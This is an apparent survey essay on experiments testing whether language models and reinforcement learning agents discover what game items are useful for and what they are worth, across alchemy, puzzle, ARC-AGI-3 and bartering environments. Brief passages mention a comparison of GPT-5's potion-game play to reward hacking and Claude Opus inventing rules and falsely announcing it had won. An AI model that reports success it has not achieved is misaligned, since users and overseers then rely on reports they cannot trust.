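The ablation is some evidence that the model used the late feature when choosing, which counts against the idea that it had already decided by then. A feature in layer 1 can predict a choice without causing it. For example, if the model tends to pick elements it has rarely used, a feature that tracks how often each element appears in the record will predict its choices, and this information is available from the start. The later layers can still change the answer. The experiment shows that Llama contained some information about usefulness and made little use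 of it, though it is less clear why.

Longer reasoning seems to explain the differences between models better. DeepSeek-R1, another model trained to reason before answering, performed at about the human level. In the later conference version, Pan and colleagues compared the models' written reasoning and found that GPT-4o's was short, while DeepSeek-R1's reviewed earlier attempts and possible combinations. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 considered many pairs and then tried combining city with water, expecting a port or harbour. The combination failed, but the guess was sensible and depended on knowing what cities are.

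OpenAI and Meta have long since replaced all four of the original models. The results still help compare models that reason at length with models that don't, but they are weak evidence about the limits of current language models.

### Did o1 remember the recipes?

Little Alchemy 2 had more than ten million downloads by 2021, and players share its recipes online, so o1's training data may have included many of them. In that case, the 177 elements o1 made would be evidence of memorisation rather than of an ability to recognise what is useful.

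o1 probably did not remember every recipe, because a player who did could make a new element on every attempt and finish with about 500, while o1 succeeded on about a third of its attempts. The other models had also trained on huge amounts of web text and did much worse. But o1 might have remembered only the popular recipes, or been better than the others at retrieving what it had read. Either would have put it far ahead.

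The weight that o1 gave to usefulness doesn't show that it considered what elements led to. The measure includes the probability that a pair works, so a model that only remembered which pairs work would also appear to value useful elements. Brändle and colleagues checked for this in people by comparing successful pairs only with other successful pairs. The same check on o1 would be informative, and testing it on Tiny Pixels would be more so, because no website lists what that game's elements, such as vode and flut, make together.

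### Potions with arbitrary recipes

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a potion game in which ordinary knowledge doesn't help. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions, then picks two or four ingredients in order from a set of four. There are 12 ways to pick two and 24 ways to pick four, and only one is right. The ingredients have familiar names, such as mushrooms and frog, but the researchers assigned them to recipes arbitrarily.

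Some potions are ingredients of others, and learning one recipe can help the player work out another. The player doesn't have to make or save the potions it uses as ingredients, so it accumulates knowledge rather than potions. After 12 practice turns and 144 turns of free choice, the player took a surprise test, without feedback, on every potion and on two new ones whose recipes it could work out from the others.

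Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model. They also ran the models on a version of the game that replaced the names of the potions and ingredients with invented words, such as "daxes" and "blickets". The table gives the average percentage of correct recipes.

| Player | Free choice | Test on six potions | Test on two new potions | Test on six, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
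| People | 40 | 64 | 15 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 9 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 32 |

GPT-5 did very well until the test and then did badly. During free choice, it found a potion that worked and stuck with it, picking the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time. Its median test score was 17%, or one in six, which is what a player gets by knowing one recipe and none of the others.

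Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. But they told the models how the game worked without giving them a goal. GPT-5 did exactly what an agent should do if it wants a full flask every turn, whereas an agent that doesn't know which potion it will want later should learn all six, for the same reason that a larger set of options is worth more in Kreps's model. GPT-5's test score may therefore reflect how it interpreted the goal more than what it could learn. The researchers also ran it with minimal reasoning, although asking it to think step by step raised the score only to 32%.

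Gemini 2.5 Pro learned all the recipes, whether or not the words were familiar. But it scored only 9% on the two new potions, where guessing would score 4% or 8%, depending on the number of ingredients. So a model can know every recipe and still fail to use what they have in common. People didn't do much better. They averaged 15%, with a median of zero.

Replacing the item names in the potion game with invented words made little difference to most of the models. However, the word "frog" had given no clue to the recipes, whereas the name "human" in Little Alchemy 2 is a strong clue to what the element can make. The result shows that Gemini can learn arbitrary recipes for meaningless items, but not that it could have managed without the clues in Little Alchemy 2.

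Molinaro and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 use the website they built for people. It was right on 27% of the free choices and 18% of the test, and it tended to repeat a recipe even after it failed. Unlike the models that received the game as text, GPT-5.4 had to operate a visual interface, so its low scores may partly reflect trouble with the website.

### Parts for an unnamed machine

The player in the potion game knows that recipes exist. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) instead tested whether models would find a use for items without being told there was one. In its game, the player has to open eight locked doors within 36 actions. Examining a door releases a part and the key to a random door, often a key the player already has. There are three kinds of part, and one pair of them makes a machine that produces the key to any door. The parts and the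 machine have new random names in every game.

A player can ignore the parts and keep examining doors. When k of the eight keys are missing, each examination has a k/8 chance of producing a new one, so it takes 8/k examinations on average. Collecting and using all the keys therefore takes about

$8\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac18\right) + 8 \approx 30$

actions. A competent player who builds the machine needs about 18 to 21. Parts are resources here in the same way as dax, because they have no use except in the recipe, and the player must discover the recipe.

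Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played eight games each. Each model built the machine in three to seven games, and always used it once it had it. But 22% to 43% of each model's actions made no progress, and each opened all the doors in only three to six games. With so few games, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, ran a larger version with ten models and 180 games for each. They split success into steps:

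$S = C \times R \times E + G.$

C is the probability that the player ever holds the right parts, R is the probability that it then builds the machine, and E is the probability that it wins after building it. G is the probability of winning without the machine. If a model holds the right parts in 90% of games, builds the machine in half of those, and then wins 80% of the time, it wins with the machine in 36% of all games.

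Larger models generally won more games and were better at collecting the parts and using the machine, but they were often less likely to build it once they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion-parameter version.

Failing to build the machine can be reasonable if the player doesn't know it exists. In the game with eight doors and three kinds of part, trying every pair takes at most three actions, and the machine saves about ten. If the player thinks such a machine exists with probability p, trying is worthwhile when 10p > 3(1 − p), or when p is above 23%. Most players should have thought the chance was higher than that, because the instructions listed "combine" among the available actions. A player who is confident of finding the keys without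 the machine has less reason to try.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues examined this with a second task, in which Qwen models had to do a long division and had 4 to 20 tools, each named with a single letter. One tool gave the answer and the others did nothing. As Qwen3.5 grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, its chance of finding the right tool fell from 29% to 2%, while its overall success rose from 46% to 88%. The largest version solved 157 of 180 problems itself, so it rarely needed a tool. But the largest model in the older Qwen3 family also ignored the tools, although it couldn't solve any of the problems itself.

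When the models were told that exactly one tool could solve the problem, but not which one, the rate of finding it rose to 60% for the largest Qwen3.5 model and from 6% to 85% for the largest Qwen3 model. An agent with only a fixed list of valuations shouldn't have benefited from this hint, or from the hint that some items in the token world are ingredients.

However, the models could only find the right tool by calling them one after another, because all the tools had the same description, took no input and returned "no result" unless they were the right one. The hint shows that the models could search when they had a reason to, but often didn't look for a reason themselves. It doesn't show that they could infer how useful a tool was from partial evidence, as an agent must do when it knows one recipe for dax and suspects there are others.

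### How the new names can mislead

The choice of replacement names can matter more than removing the originals. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave Claude Opus the same 40 games of doors and parts with three kinds of label. It won 26 games with single letters, 24 with invented words such as "mifkand", and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r".

With random strings as names, the model lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. Random strings don't always have this effect, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks despite them.

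Invented words caused a different problem. Opus sometimes treated them as names from a fantasy game and made up rules to match, including a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault. It also made up messages announcing that it had won. One of the invented words, "varmkey", ends in "key", which is a familiar resource. Meaningless words can still suggest a kind of story, and a model may then bring in values from similar stories in its training data.

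Single letters avoid both problems in a small game, but Tiny Pixels has 345 elements, far more than the alphabet has letters. One alternative is to train models on games with meaningless names until they stop relying on names.

### What renaming has left untested

These experiments show that recent models can learn arbitrary recipes, and can build and use a machine with an uninformative name. The experiments don't test whether a model can tell which of many unnamed items will be most useful, because in the potion game the names had never been informative, and in the game with doors there was only one thing to build. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in either experiment.

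A version of Tiny Pixels for language models would be a better test if it gave them thousands of attempts. After that many, some elements would have led to dozens of others and some to none, and a model might detect patterns, such as that elements made from vodes usually combine well. The experimenter could then offer it a choice between two new elements and reveal only what each was made from. A model that preferred the more useful one would have inferred its value from the recipes, since it could not have identified that element from its name or from anything it had read.

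Even this would leave out quantities, because none of these games makes players give up one useful thing to get another, apart from the actions they spend. A player could identify every useful element in Little Alchemy 2 without ever having to decide how much of one to trade for another.

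## Environments whose rules must be discovered

The survival game *Mars* keeps names such as "wood" and "diamond" but changes what the things are good for, whereas Tiny Pixels kept the recipes of a familiar game and removed the names. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted *Mars* from Crafter, a Minecraft-style game where the player tries to stay alive and reach 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making an iron sword.

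### Familiar names with altered rules

In ordinary Crafter, the player chops down trees for wood, uses the wood to build a table, and needs the table to make any tool. The player collects diamonds last and needs only one, because no recipe uses them. In one altered world, a table requires two diamonds, which the player can dig up by hand, so a player with one diamond needs another. Wood comes from grass in this world, so searching for trees doesn't help the player get it.

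Tang and colleagues altered three kinds of rule, separately and together: where materials lie and what is safe to walk on, what feeds or harms the player, and which tools and materials each task requires. They also gave each world more of every material than the tasks needed. The surplus keeps the game fair, but it means players seldom have to choose between two uses of a scarce material.

They tested GPT-4 in four ways. In the simplest, the model just reasoned as it played. A second version also reflected on its past results, and a third stored plans that had worked. Over five rounds of play, the fourth stored plans and also wrote down the rules it thought it had found. For comparison, they trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent that learns a world model, for a million steps in ordinary Crafter and then tested it in the altered worlds. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues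 (2025) later had a language model turn its experience into short programs that predict whether an action will succeed. The table below, which includes the simplest GPT-4 version and the one that wrote down rules, gives average points, with one point for each achievement and a tenth of a point for each unit of health gained or lost.

| Rules altered | GPT-4 | GPT-4 writing rules | DreamerV3 trained in Crafter | WALL-E 2.0 |
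|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| Requirements | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Terrain and requirements | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Survival and requirements | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

People who were already good at Crafter earned 16 to 18 points in the altered worlds after five rounds of practice.

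Altering the requirements, which largely determine which things are resources, hurt every agent more than any other single change. DreamerV3's score fell from 11.5 points to 3.0. When Tang and colleagues trained it in the altered world from the start, it scored 8.8, which suggests that the world was only somewhat harder and that most of what DreamerV3 had learned in Crafter didn't help there.

GPT-4 often failed to find the new rules. When Tang and colleagues gave it the rules of a world with altered survival and requirements, its average rose from 1.5 to 4.9 points, whereas giving it the rules of ordinary Crafter in that game raised its average only from 7.7 to 7.9. It also failed to use what it had found. In one case, it noted that a table takes two diamonds, then planned to start by getting more wood. In another, it mined a diamond block, received coal, and recorded that mining such a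 block yields a diamond. In the world with altered requirements, reminding GPT-4 of Crafter's ordinary rules cut its average from 5.0 to 1.8.

The programs in WALL-E 2.0 avoid part of this problem because they overrule the language model whenever the two disagree. Zhou and colleagues compare the methods on a second score, which counts rare achievements more heavily. If an agent reaches achievement i in $s_i$ per cent of its games, the score is

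$S = \exp\left(\dfrac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1.$

An agent that always reached the same 11 achievements and never the others would score only 9%. WALL-E 2.0 averaged 15.3% over the eight worlds, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4 writing rules. More than half of that gap came from the world with altered survival rules, where WALL-E 2.0 did better than in ordinary Crafter. An altered world can therefore be easier, so it is hard to attribute the differences between rows of the table to unfamiliarity alone. With all three kinds of rule altered, WALL-E 2.0 scored 2.2%.

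### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games that come with no instructions and, unlike Mars, no stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few buttons or, in some games, by clicking on a cell. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules that the player should have learned by then.

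The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical person takes $h_\ell$ actions on level ℓ, and an AI system takes $a_\ell$ and completes the first k of L levels, its score for the game is

$\dfrac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell\,\min\!\big(1.15,\ (h_\ell/a_\ell)^2\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell},$

with a cap so that speed on early levels can't make up for missing later ones. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for that level. If it completes only the first of six levels at that pace, it scores 0.25/21, or 1.2%, for the game. When the full set came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and every frontier model scored below 1%. On this scale, such a score is compatible with completing a few first levels.

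ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. In the most common failure, the models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule they could plan with. In one game, Opus found within six moves that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never concluded that it should rotate the container before pouring to copy the picture in the corner. Similarly, an agent in the token world could see that combining a dax and a fep makes a blick, and still not save its dax to make one.

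The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 confused ls20 with Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to break bricks. In ls20, the player must instead find the right combination of changes to a symbol, so GPT-5.5 spent its moves testing a theory that had nothing to do with the game. Even with names and pictures removed, a rough visual resemblance led it to apply familiar rules.

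Winning a level didn't always help either. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often thought of the right one but kept considering others instead of acting on it.

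### From below 1% to 100%

Models soon got much better. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up, where OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and GPT-6.2 100%.

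Astra had the same games and the same information about them in both set-ups, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from how well it could keep and reuse its earlier work. With OpenAI's software, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. If a model works out what a button does and then loses that information, it has to repeat the experiment, and each repeat lowers the score.

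Astra recorded what it had worked out in its own shorthand, a mix of algebra and computer code. One note listed the screen position of each control and what the control did. Another set out a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2, then shorten the first to 1. In a game that involved carrying things, Astra kept track of the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and whether its hands were empty. According to the theorem about general agents, a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment's rules in some form, and Astra wrote much of its model down. When it could also run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

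On 96% of levels, Astra with OpenAI's context management used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used 52% fewer per level. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for their skill at puzzles. Only moves in the game count as actions, so Astra needed less experience of each game than most people but did not necessarily do less work. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed.

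Smaller and open models are far behind, even when they do well on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule from worked examples.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4 | 10.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 |
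| Muse Spark Open | 57.5 | 0.4 |

Sonnet and Inkling perform almost equally well at inferring rules from examples that someone else has chosen. But when they have to produce the evidence themselves by acting, Sonnet's score is nearly 30 times Inkling's. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because the top scores seem to rely on software that the model's developer designed to manage its memory.

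ARC Prize also points out that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. A button that rotates an object once will do so again in the same situation, so one trial can show what the button does, which isn't true of a key that sometimes jams. Each game has a definite goal for the player to find, so the games don't test how an agent values its options when its goal is still open.

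### Rules written as programs

Astra decided for itself what to write down. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built software that has a language model write the rules of its environment as a program P. Given what the agent sees, $o_t$, the action it is considering, $a_t$, and anything it has to remember, $z_t$, the program predicts what the agent will see next:

$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t).$

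The software replays every recorded move to check whether the program predicts the result. The model corrects the program where it fails, then uses the program to search for a plan without using moves in the real game. The software carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as something happens that the program didn't predict.

In the token world, such a program would contain the recipes. If the recipe for tomas changed from two fep to three, the agent's first attempt to make one with two would fail, contradicting the program. The agent would only have to correct one line before recalculating its prices.

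On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% when it could write code and notes, and 99.2% with Schema's tools. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested in the basic set-up, without any tools, had scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Many of the low scores in the spring and summer therefore came from models that could discover the rules but had no good way to record, check and use them.

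The result for Fable 5 also bears on whether models did well because they had trained on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, where it noticed Gemini 3 using the usual number codes for colours without having been told them. GPT-6 Astra's training data ran until April 2026, a month after the full set of public ARC-AGI-3 games appeared. ARC Prize scored it on private games, but training on the public ones, or on imitations of them, could still have helped. Fable 5's training data ended in January 2026, before most of the public games came out, though ARC Prize had released a few, including ls20, in a July 2025 preview. Its 99.2% score is good evidence that a model can master games it hasn't seen in training, although Schema's designers could see the public games and may have adjusted the software to suit them.

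Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which mattered, running Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. Having the model describe the rules in prose instead of a program lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the search for plans lowered it to 59.2%. Removing the check that stops the agent when a prediction fails lowered it the most, to 52.4%. Without that check, the agent took 58% of its actions after something in the plan had already gone wrong.

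### An energy supply that runs out

ls20, the game that GPT-5.5 took for Breakout, contains a resource in the ordinary sense. The player carries a symbol, has to change it until it matches a target, and must then reach the goal before its energy runs out. Yellow stations refill the energy, and each one works only once. No text explains any of this, and an agent that believes it is playing Breakout has no reason to go near a station.

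In the version of Schema that didn't stop for failed predictions, Opus 4.8 learned that the yellow stations refill energy. It had worked out that a nameless coloured shape was a means to something else, though it may have recognised the pattern from video games, where energy bars and refills are common, or even read about ls20 after the preview. But it assumed that stations could be reused. On the second level, it committed to a plan of 43 actions that included returning to a used station. The first action moved the player off that station and showed bare floor where the program had predicted the station would still be. The agent carried on through the other 42 actions, went back to the empty spot, and ran out of energy. It then changed its program so that using a station removes it.

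This error affects how much a station is worth. If stations were reusable, a second one beside the first would be worthless. Because each works only once, the second provides another refill, and a used one is worthless. Opus identified the right resource but was wrong about how it runs out, much like an agent that knows tomas need fep but has the number wrong.

With all of Schema's tools, Opus 4.8 completed the seven levels of ls20 in 642 actions and Fable 5 in 497, compared with 776 for people. On the fifth level, the player must meet a moving marker at the right moment to rotate its symbol, and still have enough energy to reach the goal. When Opus began this level without the search tool, its program had correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but it still took 233 actions, compared with 65 with the tool. Knowing how energy works was therefore much less useful to an agent that had to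 plan its route without the search tool.

These results still don't show how much an agent values a refill. A search for a route to the goal only has to reject routes that run out of energy, so it never needs to assign a value to a station. An experimenter could measure this value by offering a choice, such as a longer route past two stations or a shorter one past a single station, and varying how much energy the rest of the level requires. In ls20, the agent only has to keep one supply from running out, so it can score perfectly without working out how much of one resource to give up for another.

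Lives are another limited supply, and they appear in DiG-bench, the set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player has to find out which strings of the letters a to d satisfy a secret rule. It can test strings freely, then takes a quiz in which it loses a life for each wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra, using Schema, first found that "a" passed and guessed that strings had to end in "a". When "ba" failed, it guessed that they also had to start with "a". Then "ac" passed, so it guessed instead that strings needed more a's than b's. It chose three more strings to test this, then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

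Over the 21 public games, at medium reasoning effort, Schema reduced the lives Astra lost from 96 to 34 and raised the games Astra won from 11 to 19. Astra experimented where doing so used no lives and saved its lives for the quiz, as an agent that understood the value of a life would. However, Schema showed Astra how much of each limited supply remained, so Astra didn't have to discover that lives were limited.

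### Carrying knowledge into a new environment

An agent can sometimes reuse a rule it discovered in one place when it reaches another. Zeng and colleagues recorded a clear success in MazeBench, a single world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After about 2,600 actions, Astra found that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a new room with an ice maze, added the layout to its program, and found a 38-action route to the gem. Its existing code for sliding needed no changes, and every prediction along the route was correct. Astra collected 33 gems in all, slightly more than the median of 29 among the top 50 human players, though the best players had 80.

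Moving between separate environments is harder because some of the old rules no longer apply. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenLock, a virtual room with seven levers and a door. Four of the levers do nothing. On each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. Three different sequences open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all.

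In the transfer test, the player already had the solutions to another lock with the same causal structure but different lever positions. For example, in both locks one lever might control two others. The table gives the average number of attempts.

| Player | No earlier lock | With an earlier lock | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% |
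| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −11% |

Among the models, only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 took slightly more attempts with the earlier solutions than without them. People needed fewer attempts even to find their first solution to the new lock, but no model reliably did. The models' gains came from the second solution onwards. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry over an abstract structure, while models first have to connect it to the new lock's particular levers.

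Other explanations are possible. The models read the earlier solutions as text, so they got the structure without any practice at working it out. People who had worked on a lock may have learned general habits, such as testing one lever at a time, which would help from the first attempt. Gemini also had less room to improve, since finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, and even without an earlier lock it needed fewer attempts than people who had worked on one. Its small transfer effect therefore doesn't mean it is worse at handling new locks. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

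Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, tried to train the ability to learn an environment and use that knowledge later. Their model solves a series of tasks in the same environment and writes itself a note after each one. Training credits each attempt with the average reward of that task and all the later ones in the series:

$R_j = \dfrac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell,$

where S is the number of tasks, counted from zero. Suppose a model spends the first of four tasks finding out what the buttons do and fails it, but then solves the other three. The first attempt gets a credit of 0.75. If it solves the first task by luck, learns nothing and then succeeds one time in five, the average credit is only 0.4. Ordinary training on single tasks would reward the lucky attempt and not the informative one.

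In one game, the player crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, using four buttons whose directions change from one environment to the next. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. Training raised these figures to 45% and 76%. First tasks remain hard because a player standing next to a hole may have to press a button without knowing its direction.

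Another game, Alchemy-Random, is similar to the token world. Each environment has its own recipes and meaningless names, and the player has to make a particular element in a few moves. After one success, a model noted that lqlrr and gwzzz make hjklt, that lqlrr and vbpzh make nlji, that hjklt and nlji make joouk, and that two joouks make the target. A reader can tell from this note which starting elements matter, because lqlrr is used in both of the first two recipes and the fourth starting element, bbtrt, has no known use. The model recorded only the recipes and some general advice, such as working upwards from the simplest elements. It didn't comment on which elements were most useful, and didn't need to, because it had a target and a list of recipes.

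Training on the frozen lake alone also improved the model's results in Alchemy-Random, where none of the lake's facts apply. The model must have learned something more general, such as how to explore, take notes and use them. Training on both games helped with harder versions of each, including larger maps, more elements and longer series of tasks. The evidence for transfer to a third game, which simulates a computer terminal, is weaker. Scores rose, but the model did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were largely unrelated, and they advise caution about the result.

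They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three scientific and engineering tasks. In one, the model had to cross a grid where each cell had a hidden cost, and each trip revealed the costs near its path. Until the model learned through training to use this information, having its own notes and part of the map made it do worse on later trips than on the first. After training on all three tasks, it roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's much stronger model, on new environments of the same kinds.

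Chen and colleagues also worked out when this kind of training goes wrong. In their simplest example, an agent sees the rewards for two actions and chooses one. In some environments the reward is 0.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, and in the rest these are reversed. If the first kind makes up 80% of training, an agent that ignores the rewards it sees and always takes the first action averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, only slightly below the best possible 0.6. In their simulations, an agent trained on this mix developed a strong preference for the first action and kept choosing it even when it could see that the second had a higher reward. With very long training and no limit on its weights, the agent would eventually choose correctly in both kinds of environment, but some of the bias would remain. When the two kinds were equally common, no lasting bias developed.

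The same could happen with resources. An agent might train on thousands of token worlds, each with new names and recipes, but with dax-like ingredients scarce in four out of five. It might learn to read recipes and still overvalue dax-like ingredients. To prevent this, the designer would have to vary which ingredient is scarce as carefully as the names.

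## Whether agents learn exchange rates

An agent can know that dax and fep are both useful without knowing that one fep is worth two dax. Trade is the natural way to test whether an agent knows the exchange rate, because traders have to state how much of one thing they would give for another.

### Prices among bartering agents

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studies reinforcement learning agents in a game called Fruit Market. Ten agents walk around a map of apple and banana trees. Half are Apple Farmers, who always succeed at picking apples but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They get 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for a banana. The other half are Banana Farmers, for whom the roles of the two fruits are reversed. An agent can offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other, and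 the game carries out the swap when two nearby agents' offers are compatible. Nobody tells the agents what the offers do.

The researchers measured the price of apples as the average number of bananas given per apple in completed trades. When both kinds of tree were equally common, the agents began by swapping one apple for one banana and eventually settled on three for three, a price of 1. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas, a price of 0.67. The rules did not force these prices. An Apple Farmer gained by selling at any price above an eighth of a banana, and a Banana Farmer gained by buying at any price below eight bananas, so every offer in the game was better for both than eating their own crop.

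Changing how much the agents liked the fruit had less effect. When Banana Farmers got five times as many points for an apple, neither the price of apples nor the number grown went up. This surprised Johanson and colleagues, who had expected the buyers to outbid one another. But the agents may not have been making a mistake. If both sides sell everything they grow, the price of an apple in bananas is the number of bananas grown divided by the number of apples grown. Buyers who like apples more can't raise that price if they have no more bananas to pay with.

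Exchange rates also came to differ between places. One map had an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them, separated by walls that agents could trade across but not walk through. When the neutral region had only a quarter of its usual trees, about half of the agents there became merchants. A merchant could buy three apples for one banana on one side and sell every two apples for three bananas on the other, turning one banana into 4.5. Apple Farmers who became merchants earned 22% more than neighbours who only farmed, and Banana Farmers who did so earned 32% more. An Apple Farmer buying apples to resell had to give up a banana worth 8 points for apples worth 3, so it was valuing the apples by what it could trade them for.

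Menger thought that money begins in a similar way, when people accept goods to resell them. But Fruit Market has only two goods, so neither can serve as a medium of exchange. The agents also needed a way to make offers before they would trade. According to *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when they had to drop and pick up fruit instead, they learned not to give any away.

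Fruit Market doesn't show whether trained agents would change their prices when supply changes. Johanson and colleagues trained a new population from scratch for every condition, for about 800,000 episodes per agent, so the agents that sold apples cheaply had never encountered a shortage of them. Training adjusted prices to the local supply, but the researchers never made apples scarce for a trained population to see whether it would raise the price at once, slowly or not at all.

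### Language models that trade and run businesses

Language models have been trained on text about prices before they make their first trade. In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) had models play a version of the board game Sidereal Confluence, where players own converters that turn some resources into others. No player has everything its converters need, so players barter before each round of production. They also bid for colonies and technologies with a resource called Ships.

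The game lists a value for each resource, but models sometimes valued Ships well above the listed figure. GPT-4o-mini gave three units of Industry (listed at 3 in total) for one Ship (listed at 1). Qwen-Plus asked for goods listed at 5.5 in return for a Ship. Feng and colleagues attribute this to what the models learned to associate with the word "Ships" in training, which would mean they brought the higher value into the game with them.

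However, the listed values are for scoring at the end of the game. Earlier, a Ship could be worth several times as much if a player used it to win an auction for a productive technology, and the paper's formula for a player's position includes the future output of the player's converters. The examples are also only a few that the researchers picked from the records. An experimenter could test whether the name mattered by calling the Ships something meaningless, but finding out whether the price was wrong would require calculating what a player could win with another Ship.

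Other experiments leave agents less to infer. In a barter game from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), each agent knows from the rules how many points it gets per unit of each good. The points add up, so an item's marginal value never changes. Even when values are clear, agents may trade badly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) replaced people with language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. The models' markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human ones, or didn't reach it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), competing sellers undercut one another until they were charging less than their goods cost. That could reflect poor strategy rather than a misjudgement of what the goods were worth.

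Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language model agents in a simulated tourist district in Nepal to test how they respond to changes in demand. Some of the agents owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Tourist arrivals rose 12-fold and business revenue rose 4.62-fold between the quietest and busiest conditions, but wages barely changed. In every condition, the owners repriced only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

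The agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 tool calls. This suggests that they rarely considered changing a price, but not that they would have chosen a bad one. They were also reluctant to spend. When the researchers gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each, 96.7% of the resulting gap in wealth remained after 311 simulated hours. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. This looks a little like accumulating money for its own sake, although money is useful only for what it can buy. But the simulation had no score to maximise, and keeping savings for two weeks can be reasonable.

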